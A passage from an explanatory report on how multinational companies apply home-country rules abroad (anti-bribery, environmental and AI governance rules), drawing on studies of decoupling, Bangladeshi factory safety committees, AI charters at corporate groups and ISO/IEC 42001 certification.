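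The pause lasted about four months. In June 2025 the Justice Department issued guidelines that favour cases involving drug cartels, harm to identifiable American competitors, national security, or strong signs of corrupt intent by particular people. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) notes that prosecutions continued but fell below historical norms. WilmerHale's *FCPA Year in Review* counts seven Justice Department actions in 2025, only two of them against companies, the lowest level since the firm began tracking them in 2010. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which shares responsibility for the Act, brought none. During Trump's first term the two agencies brought 164 actions in four years, more than in either the four years before or the four years after. Enforcement of the same statute has therefore varied widely under the same president.

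The new priorities affect which foreign conduct matters to American prosecutors. Arnold & Porter's *Global Anti-Corruption Insights* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the department moved to drop charges against businessmen associated with India's Adani Group over an alleged $250 million bribery scheme. One of its reasons was that the alleged conduct "did not have any effect on U.S. companies". Cases against individuals have continued, and Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for October 2026* (2026) records guilty pleas from two former executives in October. In November the department brought its first case under a 2023 law that punishes foreign officials who take bribes. WilmerHale's *DOJ Announces First Enforcement of the Foreign Extortion Prevention Act* (2026) warns that such cases may expose companies to greater scrutiny even when the companies are not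 the original target.

Other countries have continued to act against bribery despite the American pause. In May 2026 the British defence company Ultra Electronics agreed to pay about £15 million for failing to prevent bribery linked to contracts in Algeria and Oman. The EU adopted a new anti-corruption directive in April, and in October Brazil settled with a Swiss company that makes security-printing equipment. A multinational that dismantled its anti-bribery programme because of the American pause would still risk prosecution in several other countries. The number of prosecutions doesn't show whether any have done so. Finding out would be a good test of whether companies had come to value these controls or kept them only out of fear.

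### Environmental standards and dirty industries

The evidence on environmental rules is mixed, but some of it suggests that multinationals bring better practices with them when they operate abroad. *Investing Up* (Prakash and Potoski, 2007) examined how ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management systems, spread between countries. The source of a country's foreign investment mattered more than the amount. Certification was more common in host countries whose investors came from places where it was already widespread.

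This is consistent with parent companies telling their subsidiaries to get certified. But national totals don't show who held the certificates, and some may have gone to local suppliers trying to win contracts with foreign companies. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a certificate also doesn't prove results.

The other view, which economists call the *pollution haven hypothesis*, is that strict rules at home push dirty production abroad by raising costs, while lax rules elsewhere attract it. The "green haven" hypothesis predicts the reverse for some industries, where a reputation for clean production is worth more to a company than the money it would save under weak rules.

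The working paper *Environmental regulation and FDI* (Carril-Caccia, Cuadros and Milgram Baleix, 2026) tested both ideas on 79,696 manufacturing investments from 75 countries into 105 countries between 2003 and 2018. It measured environmental regulation with a survey asking business executives how strict their country's rules were and how consistently officials enforced them. It used a gravity model, which predicts investment between two countries from features such as their size and the ties between them, to test whether regulation made a further difference.

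Across all the investments combined, neither stricter environmental rules at home nor laxer ones in the host country had a significant effect on the number of projects. This is likely because the cost of obeying environmental rules is small compared with the other factors that decide where a factory goes, such as market size and supplier quality.

The average hid differences between types of investment and between industries, though. Stricter home-country rules went with more purchases of existing businesses abroad. A 10% increase in the regulation score was associated with about 3% more foreign acquisitions, but no significant change in new plants built from scratch. The shift was clearest in polluting industries, where both acquisitions and new plants moved towards low- and middle-income countries as rich countries became stricter, as the pollution haven hypothesis predicts. In cleaner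 industries, new plants tended to go to countries with strict rules, as the green haven hypothesis predicts.

Acquisitions may be a particularly worrying way for dirty production to move. Carril-Caccia and colleagues cite German research which found that strict host-country rules deterred companies from building new polluting plants but had much less effect on purchases of existing ones. One explanation is that governments often let older plants keep the looser standards they started with. An acquired plant also comes with its own managers, equipment and habits, so the parent takes on more pollution in the kind of unit whose working practices it will find hardest to change.

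These results have limits. The researchers counted projects, so a small workshop weighs as much as a large refinery, and they did not measure pollution. They also did not observe what happened at home, so they could not tell whether a company that bought a foreign chemical plant after rules tightened at home was replacing a plant it had closed or expanding. Executives who complain about strict rules may also rate their country's rules as stricter than they are, which would make the measure of regulation less accurate.

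### Three responses to a home rule

A company facing a stricter rule at home can respond in three ways abroad. It can *export* the rule by applying it in its foreign units, as multinationals partly did with pay. It can *withdraw* by doing less business where the rule would be hard to follow, as many did in the most corrupt countries. Or it can *relocate the risk* by keeping the business but moving the dangerous part to a place or company that the rule doesn't reach. Relocating the risk doesn't always involve crossing a border, since a firm can let a local agent pay the bribes.

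One company can do all three at once, and withdrawal can look like export in group-wide figures. Suppose a group has ten subsidiaries and six of them have good controls. If it sells two of the weak ones, the share with good controls rises from 60% to 75%, even though no subsidiary has changed its practices. The two it sold may well be worse off under their new owner. To tell a real improvement from a sale, researchers have to follow the same subsidiaries over time, including those that leave the group.

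Cost probably has a strong influence on which response a company chooses. A large multinational can easily afford to raise the pay of a few guards and cleaners. Anti-bribery controls cost more and can lose the company contracts, and the firms that found them hardest to maintain held back their investment most. Relocating the risk is attractive when the activity is profitable and easy to move. Heavy industry is not always easy to move, because equipment such as furnaces has to be left behind, which may be one reason the pollution-haven effect is so hard to find in aggregate data.

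AI is much easier to move than a furnace. In the earlier example, a bank's parent company wants a person to review every loan application that the bank's software refuses. A subsidiary could export the rule by hiring and training reviewers. It could withdraw by giving up automated lending, though some of its customers might then turn to a lender with no reviewers. Or it could relocate the risk by passing applications to a local partner whose own software decides whom to refuse. The partner's refusals would not appear in the bank's records, so an auditor from head office would find that a person had reviewed every refusal on file.

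## Why are some rules adopted on paper only, and what changes that?

Clean records can mislead head office even when the bank's subsidiary handles every application itself. If reviewers sign each form without opening the file, the monthly report looks the same as one from an office that checks every refusal. Organisation scholars call this *decoupling*, a term that covers both the gap between a formal policy and what people do, and the gap between what people do and the result they hoped the policy would bring.

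### Why would an organisation keep a rule it ignores?

The idea that organisations have departments, rules and reporting lines partly because outsiders expect them to goes back to Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a theoretical paper in sociology. Most theories at the time explained these structures as ways to coordinate complicated work. For example, a safety department and No Smoking signs make a company look responsible and help protect it from a charge of negligence, whether or not the signs stop anyone smoking.

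These expectations often get in the way of the work. A general rule may suit a particular case badly, and two outside groups may want incompatible things. An organisation can lose support if it refuses a rule, and look cynical if it keeps the rule while admitting that it doesn't suit the work. Decoupling avoids both problems by keeping the rule on the books while staff work as they see fit.

A rule adopted only on paper lasts only if nobody looks closely at what happens in practice. Managers therefore leave the work to professionals, set vague goals, avoid measuring results and let inspections become ceremonial. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information on how many they cure. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies often go along with this because it is easier to accept a credential than to check what lies behind it.

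The bank's subsidiary has the same incentives. Regulators, investors and large customers like to see an AI policy, a named officer and an annual report, but careful reviews slow down lending. The subsidiary can skip the reviews and still satisfy anyone who only reads the documents.

Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling formal rules from daily practice is bad for society. They argued that people who publicly commit to a rule often work informally to get good results, and that close inspection can damage the good faith behind that effort. This argument is more convincing for hospital doctors, who have long training and professional duties, than for loan clerks with daily quotas.

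The 1977 paper offers propositions but doesn't test them. Later fieldwork suggests that companies decouple for more than one reason. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them, and found that companies under identical pressures decoupled in different ways. Where local units responded without coordinating across the company, some responses were deliberate and others emerged without planning.

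What head office should do depends on why a rule is followed only on paper. Suppose the bank's sales division demands same-day decisions on every loan, while its compliance division demands careful reviews. Clerks will start to skim the files, although nobody has decided to fake anything. A penalty can deter a manager who is faking compliance, but it does little for an office that is trying to obey two contradictory instructions. That office needs someone at headquarters to decide which instruction takes priority.

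### Following a rule that doesn't work

A company can also do exactly what its policy requires and still achieve nothing. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this *means–ends decoupling* and consider it more common and more consequential than the familiar gap between policy and practice. Growing demands for accountability push organisations to do what their policies promise, often in areas where it is hard to tell whether the activity helps.

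Suppose the bank's reviewers read every file carefully, but each file holds only the model's score and the data the model used. If the applicant's income is wrong in that data, the reviewer sees the same wrong figure and has no way to notice. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to build ever more complex internal structures, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals. The bank might add a second reviewer, a dashboard and a quarterly report without correcting the income data.

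Both gaps differ from the ceremonial adoption that Kostova and Roth described, in which a subsidiary carries out a practice without valuing it. An auditor comparing policy with practice would find no gap in that case.

Signed forms and software logs would miss many of these failures. A better check would be to run invented applicants through the system, put deliberate errors in their refusals, and count how many of those refusals the reviewers reverse. A low count wouldn't show why reviewers let the errors through, but it would show that the rule isn't protecting applicants. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) recommends a similar change in research on corporate responsibility, from studying whether companies carry out their activities to studying how those activities affect the environment and society.

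Both kinds of decoupling can occur under management-system standards. A factory with an ISO 14001 certificate may train its staff in the week before the audit and then go back to its old habits. It may also follow its manual faithfully and still pollute heavily, because the standard sets requirements for procedures and lets the factory choose its own targets. Both problems can also occur at companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the AI standard.

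Making a standard stricter may not solve this. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) responds to work by Wijen on sustainability standards, which described a trade-off between complying with a standard and achieving its purpose. The trade-off can arise because auditors need precise, uniform rules to check, and such rules leave less room for what would work best in a particular place. For example, a bank could require reviewers to spend at least five minutes on each file, which is easy to verify. Reviewers would then spend five minutes on files that need one, and have less time for those that need thirty.

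### When head office wants only the appearance

A rule can also be adopted only ceremonially because the parent company puts little effort into implementing it, even if the subsidiary does not resist. Researchers had generally assumed that parents transfer practices to make their subsidiaries more efficient or easier to compare. Using case-study data from the Irish part of an international project on employment in multinationals, Collings and Dick (2011) argue that some parents transfer practices to prevent longer-term economic and social losses, and may then do little to implement them.

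Their fieldwork also shows that it can be hard to establish what a company wants. Managers disagreed about where a policy on permanent contracts came from. One senior manager credited the chief executive, while another recalled resistance from corporate management.

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) questions the usual assumption in theories of decoupling that policymakers sincerely want the practices they promote. If that assumption is wrong, a company that complies only on paper may sometimes be doing all that the rule-maker wanted.

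A company's motives for adopting an AI rule could easily be mixed. A bank's compliance director may sincerely want reviewers to overturn bad refusals, while the board mainly wants something to show if a newspaper reports a scandal. Local managers have to guess which motive matters more, and they will probably judge by what the parent company funds. If it orders a review of every refusal without paying for reviewers, they may conclude that completing the paperwork is enough. They could be wrong, because head office may not know what reviews cost.

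The timing of adoption may be another clue. Ansari and colleagues, in their survey of theories about how practices spread, describe one in which early adopters take up a practice because it is efficient. Once enough organisations have it, others adopt it to look legitimate, with less thought about whether it suits them. On that theory, a company that wrote its AI policy after most of its rivals is more likely to have wanted it mainly for appearance. This is weak evidence about any single company, since a late adopter may just have been waiting for good guidance.

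### What does pretending cost?

A simple calculation with invented figures shows when a subsidiary would gain by complying on paper only. Suppose that reviewing refusals properly costs the bank's subsidiary 400,000 euros in salaries, training and slower lending, while complying on paper costs 40,000 euros, mostly for filling in forms. If head office catches the subsidiary pretending, it loses 1.5 million euros through cut budgets, lost bonuses and a rushed repair of the process.

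If *p* is the chance of detection, pretending costs 40,000 + *p* × 1,500,000 euros on average. Real adoption, at 400,000 euros, is cheaper when *p* is above (400,000 − 40,000) / 1,500,000, or 24%. In general, the threshold is the extra cost of real adoption (minus any benefit to the subsidiary) divided by the loss from being caught.

| Change to the example | Calculation (thousand euros) | Chance of detection needed |
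|---|---|---|
| No change | (400 − 40) / 1,500 | 24% |
| Shared software cuts the cost of real reviews to 220 | (220 − 40) / 1,500 | 12% |
| Reviews bring in 150 from good customers the model had refused | (400 − 150 − 40) / 1,500 | 14% |
| Shared software and the extra customers together | (220 − 150 − 40) / 1,500 | 2% |
| Tougher audits raise the cost of faking to 130 | (400 − 130) / 1,500 | 18% |
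| Local managers feel only half the loss | (400 − 40) / 750 | 48% |

Audits work mainly by raising the chance of detection. If auditors visit a third of the subsidiaries each year and detect paper adoption half the time, the chance of being caught is about 17%, and a manager who weighs the risks will still pretend to comply. Visiting half the subsidiaries raises the chance to 25%, just enough to make the manager comply. Better audits also make faking harder. A dishonest office has to invent far more evidence if the auditor asks to interview the reviewers and see the refusals they reversed than if the auditor only checks signed forms.

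Shared software and local benefits lower the detection chance needed to make real adoption cheaper than pretending. At a detection chance of 17%, either one would be enough without extra audits. With both, a subsidiary has almost no reason to pretend. This may be the best argument for funding tools before inspectors, though a central tool that makes reviews quick can also make them shallow.

The last row may describe many companies best. A subsidiary's losses are not the same as its manager's, and a manager who expects to move to another country next year may never face the consequences. A 10% chance of detection each year adds up to about 27% over three years. If most of the cost of real adoption comes at the start, that cumulative risk would justify it for a manager who plans to stay, but not for one leaving in twelve months.

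The calculation assumes that managers know the odds, care only about money and can choose either option. Research on real companies shows where each assumption fails.

### Inspection helps, but threats may not

By this calculation, inspections and threats should both work, because inspections make detection more likely and threats make the consequences of being caught worse. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found support for only one of these predictions. They followed a sample of American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see when those that had committed to regulating themselves improved their compliance.

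Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions, which is not what we would expect if they were only weighing the risk of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that some enforcement tools encourage an organisation's own sense that it ought to comply and others undermine it. A manager who acts to avoid punishment may do no more than that requires.

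Selection could produce the same pattern. Facilities that volunteered without being threatened may have already wanted to improve, while threats may have pushed reluctant ones into commitments they never meant to keep. A multinational's head office should make fewer threats if the threats themselves do harm, but if they only reveal which offices were reluctant, it should keep making them and expect less from those offices.

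Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement. The facilities they studied were all in the United States, under an established regulator. A bank subsidiary in a country without an AI law has no outside inspector checking its loan model or its competitors' models, so the parent's auditors would have to do all the monitoring.

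### Safety committees in Bangladesh

An experiment in Bangladeshi clothing factories tested what happens when multinationals begin to enforce a rule that companies had widely ignored. In 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. Bangladesh then amended its labour law to require factories with at least 50 workers to set up safety committees with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted strongly because they feared the committees were a step towards collective bargaining, and the government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules.

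The law on its own had little effect. By mid-2017, four years after the amendment, only 210 of the 1,549 factories under government supervision (about 14%) had formed a committee, according to J-PAL's *Foreign multinational enforcement of local workplace safety laws in Bangladesh*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials.

A group of 29 retailers and clothing brands, including Walmart and Gap, had meanwhile formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with the Alliance to enforce the committee rule at a random half of 84 supplier factories. The other factories were the comparison group and were due to enter the programme later.

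Boudreau's (2023) working-paper version describes the enforcement. Every factory in the experiment already had a committee, at least on paper. In each of the 41 treated factories, the Alliance trained four committee members for two days and made the committee schedule its required activities. The factory then had to send evidence within two or three days of each activity. For six months the Alliance checked this evidence through phone calls, emails and site visits, some unannounced. Repeated failure to send evidence could lead to suspension by all 29 buyers at once. The threat was credible, because the Alliance suspended 179 factories from its programmes over its lifetime.

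Towards the end of the programme, 56% of the treated factories had carried out at least one risk assessment, compared with 15% of the comparison factories. Committees also met more often, for longer and more substantively. Scores on an index of legal compliance rose by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the comparison group.

The factories also became somewhat safer. They did better on an index that included an independent inspection of the production floor, and in the 62 factories with usable records, the share of workers visiting the medical clinic fell by 15–16%. Injuries in the official registers rose slightly, mainly because of minor ones, which suggests that workers and managers were reporting more of them. A company that introduces AI incident reporting should expect a similar rise in reports, which would not prove that its systems had become more dangerous.

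These results are encouraging but fall well short of full compliance. The law requires a risk assessment every quarter, and 44% of the treated factories had not done even one. Close monitoring and the prospect of losing 29 customers should have left few factories with a reason to fake compliance. According to J-PAL, Boudreau suggests that the Alliance's monitoring was imperfect, so some factories may still have expected to avoid being caught.

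Management quality probably explains more. Compliance rose by 0.42 standard deviations in the better-managed factories and by only 0.12 in the badly managed ones. Boudreau measured management before the programme began but could not assign it at random, so other differences between the factories may have contributed. The result still shows a weakness in the calculation above, which assumes that real adoption costs every unit the same. If a badly run subsidiary had to spend a million euros to get reviews working, the chance of detection needed would be 64%, and the subsidiary might not manage the change within a year however much it spent. Poor compliers also did worse in the American study of the Clean Air Act.

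About five months in, job satisfaction in the treated factories had fallen by 0.15 standard deviations relative to the others. The fall was concentrated in badly managed factories where neither compliance nor safety had improved, and J-PAL suggests that the programme may have raised hopes that those factories could not meet. At the later visit, the overall effect on satisfaction and well-being was positive, though statistically significant only in the better-managed group. The Alliance responded to the findings by training mid-level managers in how to manage safety.

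The programme had no detectable effect on wages, employment or productivity. Boudreau notes that the lack of a clear benefit to factories may help explain why owners had not set up active committees voluntarily. In the terms of the bank example, the local benefit was close to zero, so adoption depended mostly on outside pressure.

By the final visit, about ten months after the start, the treated factories had returned to the Alliance's ordinary monitoring. They still complied better with the committee law than the comparison factories did, but their lead on the safety index had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant, and their committees were no more effective. J-PAL's explanation is that the comparison factories had probably been improving their own committees because they expected the Alliance to reach them next. If so, the final comparison understates the effect of enforcement.

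The factories were suppliers, not subsidiaries, so the experiment is only indirect evidence for the corporate route. A parent company has tools the buyers lacked, such as replacing the managers or paying for better ones, and these might have helped most in the badly run factories. But the buyers had one advantage over most parents, because they could drop a supplier and buy elsewhere, while a parent that closes a profitable subsidiary mainly hurts itself. Boudreau cites research on Gap's suppliers that found a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with a threat of fewer orders.

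The buyers were also enforcing Bangladeshi law. A parent company that asks for more than local law requires has a harder time persuading local managers, who can reply that their competitors don't do the same.

### Can paper turn into practice?

Some scholars and many compliance officers would object that adopting a rule on paper is a first stage. A policy creates a job, and the person who holds it usually wants the work to matter. Written commitments also give staff, unions and journalists something to hold the company to. New recruits learn the official procedure as the normal way of working, and some of them will follow it. Meyer and Rowan partly support this view, since they expected people who publicly back a formal structure to work hard behind the scenes to make things succeed.

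The Bangladeshi committees partly fit this view. They already existed on paper, and within months many of them were meeting, inspecting and making plans. Activating an idle committee was presumably quicker than creating one. The bank's subsidiary might benefit in the same way. If its existing forms and job titles cut the cost of real reviews from 400,000 to 330,000 euros, the chance of detection needed falls from 24% to about 19%.

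The committees became active because of the Alliance, though. The treated factories changed when it began to check on them, and the comparison factories seem to have changed because they expected to be next. Neither group shows that a committee that exists only on paper will start working without outside pressure. A rule that exists only on paper can also become harder to put into practice over time. If a loan reviewer's first manager tells her to sign and move on, she learns that the review is a formality, and she will teach the same to whoever she trains.

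## What happens when a multinational sends AI rules to its business units?

The invented bank's loan review is a guess at how an AI rule would fare, but two research teams have followed real multinationals as head office introduced such rules. One is a group with more than 50 business units and the other is the drug maker AstraZeneca. Both companies use AI mainly in their own business, for work such as forecasting sales or analysing medical images. Neither team tested the AI systems, so the evidence has to come from what staff did. The rules made a difference in a unit if people there changed a decision, a test or a release because of them.

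### A charter for more than 50 businesses

The closest direct study, published by Jafari Meimandi and colleagues in October 2025, examines a multinational group whose AI charter applied to every unit before head office could check compliance. The charter set out principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy, and each unit had to work out how to follow them. The units, in retail, hospitality and other industries, ran their own data systems and chose which AI systems to build and use.

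The company asked for the assessment in 2024, and the plan ran from June 2024 to May 2025. Company staff chose which AI systems to examine, giving priority to high-risk and frequently used ones, such as those that recommend products, forecast sales or pick the audience for an advertisement. The researchers assessed each system on nine dimensions: reliability; privacy and data governance; diversity and fairness; transparency; human interaction; societal and environmental wellbeing; accountability; compliance and lawfulness; and leadership, principles and culture.

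The researchers used interviews, written answers and internal documents. They asked the company for a *model card* for each major system, a form that records what a model is for, what data it uses and how its makers evaluated it. Partway through, they began collecting written answers first and interviewing people only to clarify them, which brought in more staff from more places. But a written answer also gives a team time to describe its work favourably.

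Adoption of the charter varied widely. Much of the central guidance was advisory, lacked practical detail and was not enforced. Its influence on a unit depended heavily on relationships within the group and on whether somebody in the unit championed the subject. This fits Kostova and Roth's older finding that a subsidiary's relationship with its parent helps explain how well it adopts a practice.

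The best evidence that some units worked differently is in how they tested their models. Some routinely measured fairness, while others measured only performance. The group had developed its own tools for explaining a model's output, assessing fairness and measuring environmental impact, so a shortage of tools doesn't explain the gap. Staff often couldn't tell which measures a particular system needed. For a system that recommends handbags, fairness might mean that it works equally well for customers in every country, or that it doesn't steer women towards cheaper products. A system can pass one check and fail the other, and a charter that only lists fairness as a principle doesn't specify which to run.

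This shows a difference between units, but not that the charter changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers had no measurements from before the charter, and a unit with skilled engineers might have tested for fairness without it. They also report no case of a unit reversing a decision or delaying a release because of the group's rules.

Practices also differed by region. Expectations about consent and disclosure vary between countries, and units were inconsistent in how they adapted to local norms and in whether they checked a system's results for different demographic groups. Many specialists would blame the lack of international agreement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies* reports that 72% of an expert panel (apparently 36 people, judging by the percentages) thought international codes and standards did not agree enough for global companies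 to apply responsible-AI rules throughout their organisations. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai, in the minority, argued that companies should "stop making excuses".

The study of the 50 units gives Shah some support. Even within the same organisation, teams working on marketing, forecasting and customer service often made different assumptions and tolerated different levels of risk, and foreign law can't explain those differences. The researchers did not publish results by country, so the study can't show whether units in places without an AI law did less than the others.

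Strategy, risk, legal and engineering teams shared responsibility for spotting problems. There was often no single path for escalating a high-risk project, and a unit might deal with an incident after release without telling the rest of the group. This is a serious weakness when units share so many centrally developed systems, because a fault that one unit finds may also be present in several others.

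The study covers one corporate group, and the researchers had no access to code or data, so they couldn't say whether any system was fair or reliable. Five of the nine co-authors work for LVMH, which probably makes the critical findings more believable, since insiders have little reason to exaggerate how unevenly the group adopted its own charter. But company staff chose the systems, so the researchers may not have seen the worst cases.

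### A remedy that nobody has tried out in the study

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a three-layer framework called ARGO (Adaptive Responsible AI Governance) for groups like this one. In the *shared foundation*, head office sets the minimum for every unit: a charter, standard forms, a checklist for identifying high-risk uses, and a statement of who is responsible for what. In the *advisory and tooling layer*, central specialists supply training and software, test the guidelines on the group's own systems, and hear from units when a shared tool doesn't suit them. In the *local layer*, the business units apply the tools, monitor their models, review their own work and report incidents.

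At the hypothetical bank, head office would require a person to review every loan refusal and each subsidiary to document its lending model. Central engineers would supply the software that opens the file and logs the review. The subsidiary would appoint and train the reviewers, and would tell head office if the model refused nearly everyone from one district. The aerospace company described earlier divided its practices in much the same way.

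The researchers based the framework on problems they had seen and report no trial of it, so there is no evidence yet on whether units that follow it test more carefully or release fewer faulty systems.

Enforcement is the biggest doubt. The framework relies on units to review themselves, with no independent audits or penalties, and it advises head office to prioritize seeing what units do over controlling it. In the Bangladeshi factories, safety committees that existed on paper became active when the buyers began to check on them and could suspend a factory. If AI rules work the same way, a manager who sees no value in them could submit a clean self-assessment every year and change nothing.

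On the other hand, this parent company, unlike the clothing brands, can build some safeguards into the shared software. The study also found some evidence that tools and clear roles help. Staff were more likely to use a tool if it was part of a platform they already worked with, and units seemed to apply the rules more consistently where the company had specified who was responsible for documentation, review and monitoring.

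### AstraZeneca's audit of 2021

AstraZeneca, based in Cambridge, England, with more than 76,000 employees at the time, brought in outsiders to audit its AI governance. Its board had published principles for ethical data and AI in November 2020. Mökander and Floridi (2022) describe what followed over the next year in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*.

The company let each business area design its own arrangements, as long as they were consistent with the principles. It wrote a compliance document that turned the principles into more concrete requirements, and an online playbook for developing and using AI. It also set up an advice service and a board to review high-risk uses. In the last quarter of 2021, it hired a professional-services firm to audit the result.

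AstraZeneca's roll-out was slow. Mökander and Floridi report that the company took more than six months to write its AI principles and another year to embed them, with about four full-time staff coordinating the work. When the auditors arrived, at least a year after the board's decision, parts of the company still didn't know about the compliance document.

Staff also disagreed about which systems the rules covered. One manager insisted, "We are not doing any AI projects," and described the work as large-scale analytics using long-established statistical methods. AstraZeneca used examples to explain that the rules covered an automated test that helped decide which patients went into which arm of a clinical trial, but not an ordinary statistical test run during data analysis.

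Even units that accepted the rules understood risk differently. Research staff, many of whom worked with patients and their data, tended to think of harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of money and contracts. In *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a companion paper with three AstraZeneca employees among its five authors, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) argue that because laws differ between countries, it is not always feasible for a multinational to audit every part of the group against the same detailed requirements. A company can instead ask every unit the same open questions about how it finds and manages risk, and let managers in each region justify their answers.

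The auditors at AstraZeneca asked open questions instead of using a checklist. Managers can't answer such questions by ticking boxes, but the results depend more on the auditor's skill and are harder for head office to compare across units.

The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. The auditors interviewed managers and read documents but did not test any AI system. One participant was puzzled by this: "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" A group that audited 50 units in the same way would spend about 100,000 hours and would not learn from the audits how its models behaved.

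Some of the audit's clearest effects came before it started. Managers who knew it was coming talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas were more eager to set up ways of showing that they followed the principles. The comparison factories in Bangladesh seem to have prepared for enforcement in a similar way. One AstraZeneca employee worried that preparing for the audit was distracting from the purpose of the principles.

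Another employee said that working with the AI ethics team had prompted new ideas about how to develop a system. This is the closest the case comes to showing a changed decision, and it rests on one person's account. Mökander and Floridi aimed to describe the difficulties of auditing and did not measure whether any AI system behaved differently afterwards. They interviewed 18 people and sat in on meetings for a year. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship, which they disclose as a possible source of bias.

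### Tools that head office doesn't know about

The AstraZeneca audit took place about a year before ChatGPT was released, and AI is now much easier to use without permission. A salesperson can paste a customer list into a free chatbot, and a reviewer at the invented bank could ask one whether a refusal looks justified. The company's tests and logs would not cover these uses, because nobody has registered the tool.

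Neither study could have measured this. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues looked only at AI the group had developed itself. AstraZeneca had no full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors relied on the business areas to suggest projects to examine closely. Managers couldn't suggest a tool they didn't know their staff were using, and had little reason to suggest one they preferred to hide.

A company may also fail to apply its rules to systems it buys from others, even when everyone knows the rules. AstraZeneca's compliance document called for robust and inclusive training data, but neither the company nor its auditors could fully see what data its suppliers had used. One participant tried and failed to get the data behind a particular system. Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company sets stricter rules for the systems it builds than for those it buys, managers may outsource sensitive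 projects, which would be another way to relocate the risk. They recommend applying the same requirements to both kinds of system and adding ethical criteria to the company's existing supplier checks.

Head office could estimate unapproved use by comparing the AI systems an office reports with its network records and expense claims. If the office lists 12 outside AI services and its network records show 20, at least eight need an explanation. This would miss anything staff do on their own phones, and privacy or employment law may limit such monitoring in some countries. An anonymous survey could cover phones, but it would rely on employees admitting that they had broken a rule.

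If head office responds to such a count by punishing the offices that report the most tools, those offices will list fewer next time, whether or not their staff have stopped using them. The advice to put visibility ahead of control is therefore more convincing here than for lending or hiring systems, where a unit can report a bad system and go on harming people with it.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

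A company that wants outside evidence of its AI procedures can seek a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. A certificate typically lasts three years, with yearly surveillance audits. Private certification bodies do the audits, and ISO (2025) published specific requirements for them only in July 2025.

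An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate applies to a defined scope, which can be narrow. Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, has published a certificate that took effect in April 2026. It names one address in Copenhagen and covers the company's use of AI in software development, consulting and internal processes. It does not allow the company to label its products as certified. *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, includes sample wording that limits a certificate to a company's role as a provider of AI services or products. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, reports that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, hold certificates for only parts of their AI operations.

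A multinational can therefore hold a certificate that leaves out most of its foreign offices. Company announcements can sound broader than the certificates they describe. IQ-EQ (2025), an investor-services group, said its certificate reflected its commitment to the safe adoption of AI "across our global operations". A customer in one of its markets would need to see the certificate's scope statement and list of sites to know whether the auditors had examined the local office.

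Certificates can also spread without a parent company's orders. KPMG (2025), the accounting and consulting network, announced that its international body had been awarded one on the last day of 2025. Its member firms in Australia, Spain, India and the United States already had their own. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026) describes the network as independent firms affiliated with a central company, not subsidiaries that it owns. Demand from clients is a likelier reason for the local firms' earlier certificates than an instruction from the centre.

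It is hard to say how many organisations hold a certificate for the AI standard. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of the main international count, lists 676,232 certificates for the environmental standard ISO 14001 and 96,709 for the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but the AI standard is not among its 16 entries. Aventra Group's *Among the Giants* (2026), a press release from a Malaysian technology company, put the worldwide total at fewer than 400 in October 2026. This figure deserves little weight because a newly certified company benefits from making its certificate seem rare.

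Better counts may also miss some certificates. The 2024 figures came from the CertSearch database, which certifiers in Germany don't have to use, according to *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database*, a notice from the country's accreditation body, DAkkS. The total for AI is still likely to be far below the totals for older standards, since accredited certification for AI began only in 2024–2025. *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for AI applications, describes the evidence on adoption as thin for this reason.

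A certificate is some evidence of what a company does. The standard requires a risk assessment and, for systems that could seriously affect people, an impact assessment. If an office had never carried out either, getting certified would change its practice. But a published certificate doesn't show what the office did before, or whether an assessment led anyone to alter a system. The British Standards Institution has interviewed 16 early adopters (Adams, *Lessons from businesses adopting the world’s first AI Management System standard*), but it sells certification, and companies that volunteer early are probably more committed than those that follow.

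A certificate also doesn't prove that a company obeys the law. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't give a company the legal presumption that it complies with the EU AI Act. That presumption will depend on separate European standards.

Commercial incentives also affect which systems companies certify. BDO, another audit firm, notes in *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust* that formal certification is less common among companies that use AI only internally. A supplier can show its certificate to buyers, but a bank has less to gain from certifying a loan model it doesn't sell, even though the model's mistakes affect the bank's customers.

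## Are the companies that build frontier models a special case?

AstraZeneca spent about a year embedding its AI principles, but a company that runs its own chatbot can block a type of answer for users worldwide in an afternoon. The model runs on servers the company owns or rents, so managers in other countries don't have to write procedures or train anyone to put the change into effect.

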